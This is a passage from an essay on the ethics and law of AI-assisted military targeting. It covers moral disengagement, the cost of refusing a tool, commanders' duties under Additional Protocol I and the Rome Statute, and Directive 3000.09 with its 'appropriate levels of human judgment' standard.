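Sometimes everyone will do their job reasonably and the result will still be terrible, and nobody will deserve blame for it. This kind of case occurred in war long before AI, though software may make it more common by spreading a decision over more people.

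### People as data, and the cost of refusing a tool

The fourth argument is that targeting software weakens restraint. Soldiers' reluctance to kill depends partly on seeing the people they might kill as people. Targeting software presents them as records with scores. It also divides the decision into collecting data, classifying it, scoring it and approving the result, so each person involved can feel like a technician. Critics conclude that killing becomes easier and that armies will do more of it. *Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) adds that an illusion of precision and neutrality can hide this moral disengagement.

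Some critics go further and argue that reducing a person to a data point violates their dignity, even if the attack is lawful and hits the right target. Filler reports the usual counterargument, that this indignity may be worth accepting if the software saves lives. The dignity objection applies most directly to weapons that choose their own targets. With decision support, a person still decides to kill another person, unless the approval is only nominal, which is the problem Bode describes.

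Human restraint is also unreliable. Fear, fatigue, anger and revenge have all contributed to unlawful violence, and software feels none of them. Filler thinks that people who call machines morally superior for this reason mistake consistency for morality, since a machine can't recognise mercy either. This is a good argument against removing the human, but it matters less for decision support, where the officer can still show mercy. An officer who has just lost half a platoon may judge better with a screen that identifies the building as a clinic.

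Distance doesn't always numb people. Filler cites research on drone crews, who watch their targets for long periods, see the results in detail, and can suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something that violates one's conscience. What the screen shows may therefore matter more than how far away the target is. Turning people into data can also protect them. A map of where civilians live, for example, could keep a brigade from shelling them.

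Filler's most challenging reply is that refusing a tool also carries moral responsibility. The problem of "dirty hands" in political ethics concerns leaders who must do harm to prevent something worse, and who remain responsible for that harm even if they chose correctly. Filler applies this to a commander who rejects a more precise AI tool in favour of a familiar method that harms more civilians. That commander is not innocent, because other people suffer for the sake of the commander's clear conscience.

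The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on how often the tool fails. Suppose the brigade's usual method of clearing the far bank would kill six civilians on average. A new tool would kill four when it works properly and 20 when it fails badly. If it fails one time in ten, the expected number of deaths is:

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6

On average, the tool does slightly better than the usual method's figure of six, so refusing it would lead to more deaths. If the tool fails more than one time in eight, the usual method is better. A commander who doesn't know whether the failure rate is 5% or 20% can't tell which choice would save more lives.

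Filler criticises commanders who prefer a predictable method to a more precise but "less proven" tool, but also says that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. These views seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the drawbacks of refusing a tool count only once there is good evidence about how it fails. Little such evidence is public for military targeting. The Airwars investigation of Somalia found no sign that early AI tools had reduced civilian harm.

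The calculation also has to cover the whole campaign. If a tool halves the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one, but the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, the total rises from 200 to 300. The tool's critics and supporters could then both be right, because the army would take more care with each strike but would also find it easier to kill. An army that justifies a tool by the harm of refusing it should therefore also say how many strikes it expects to make with it.

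### The commander's legal duties

The law of armed conflict already covers much of the responsibility for attacks without mentioning software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty rule on precautions in attack, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

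These duties are the same whether a person or a machine suggested the target. If software marks a building on the far bank as an enemy post, the brigade has to verify that, just as it would verify a scout's report. Filler similarly treats blind trust in an algorithm as no better than ordering fire on an unverified report.

Software can also make the duty more demanding. "Feasible" means roughly what is practical given the circumstances, including the time and information available. A brigade with no drones might reasonably rely on yesterday's report about a building, but one that can get a fresh picture in thirty seconds will have trouble arguing that a check wasn't feasible. An army may therefore have a legal reason to use some of the time its software saves to verify targets.

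Proportionality judgements are harder to delegate to software, which can estimate the blast radius and likely casualties but can't determine how many civilian lives a crossing is worth. Filler gives the example of a religious site, where an algorithm may measure the physical damage but not the cultural or spiritual loss. A commander can use the estimate but still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

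Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, but its military law also holds commanders responsible for some crimes by subordinates.

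The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to software because a program isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. An honest mistake about a target also usually isn't a war crime, so if everyone believed a clinic was a machine-gun post, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. That leaves a gap in criminal law, though other kinds of responsibility remain. An army can remove a commander for running a careless headquarters, and the state is responsible under international law for unlawful attacks by its forces.

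### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American rules on AI in war are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 version took effect on 25 January and was the first major update since 2012.

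The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats described it as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. This is reasonable up to a point, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea needs less supervision than one that fires into a town. But a vague standard is difficult to break, because almost any level of judgement might be appropriate in some situation.

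The directive is less strict than people often assume. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. It determines which systems need extra senior review before the military can develop them. Ringquist and Thompson note that people don't need manual control of a weapon as long as they decide the limits of its use, and that the directive also calls for operator training, clear interfaces and realistic testing. The official who spoke to NOTUS overstated the directive's requirements by saying that a human operator has always been in the loop under it.

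Tan gives an example of how unclear the limits can be. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they break the law in doing so.

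The directive's wording may have changed since 2023. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain it further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could make it easier to trace a mistake beyond the nearest operator. The draft would assign realistic testing to an office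 whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

After the June draft, the House passed its own version in July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions, so the June draft shows what the committee wanted but not necessarily what will become law.

### Why decision support largely falls outside these rules

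*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A tool that ranks crossing plans for a commander falls outside that definition because it never engages a target. The Pentagon's directive covers some targeting aids, since its rules for semi-autonomous weapons include systems that find or prioritise targets for an operator. But Tan finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fit, and urges the Pentagon to address this when it updates the directive.

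The Senate draft made a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. It would have banned using AI for any decision to launch one, but it left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could then have made the launch decision personally while relying on AI to choose the targets.

International talks have followed the same path. Tan traces them to 2013, when the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The UN later set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments missed it, partly because they couldn't agree on definitions. Government experts have met yearly on the subject since 2016, and in 2025 they were still discussing a draft text and its definitions.

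These negotiations are about autonomous weapons, so even a strict, binding agreement might not cover a headquarters where people approve a machine's list of targets. Some governments have made broader statements. Filler cites a paper that China submitted to the same convention, affirming that people must remain responsible for military uses of AI. But this general principle does not set rules for testing, time limits or records.

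There are good reasons to treat autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differently. Autonomous weapons can kill without anyone approving the target, while decision support includes harmless tools such as fuel forecasts and traffic timetables. A treaty that covered all military software would be very hard to negotiate and probably impossible to verify.

Adding a nominal human check to a weapon can change which rules apply to it. A weapon that selects its own targets may need senior review under the American directive on autonomous weapons. If the army adds an operator who has ten seconds to approve each target, the same software may avoid that review, even though the operator can hardly judge anything in that time. Regulators could make the review harder to avoid by specifying what operators must be able to see, how long they must have and whether they can refuse.
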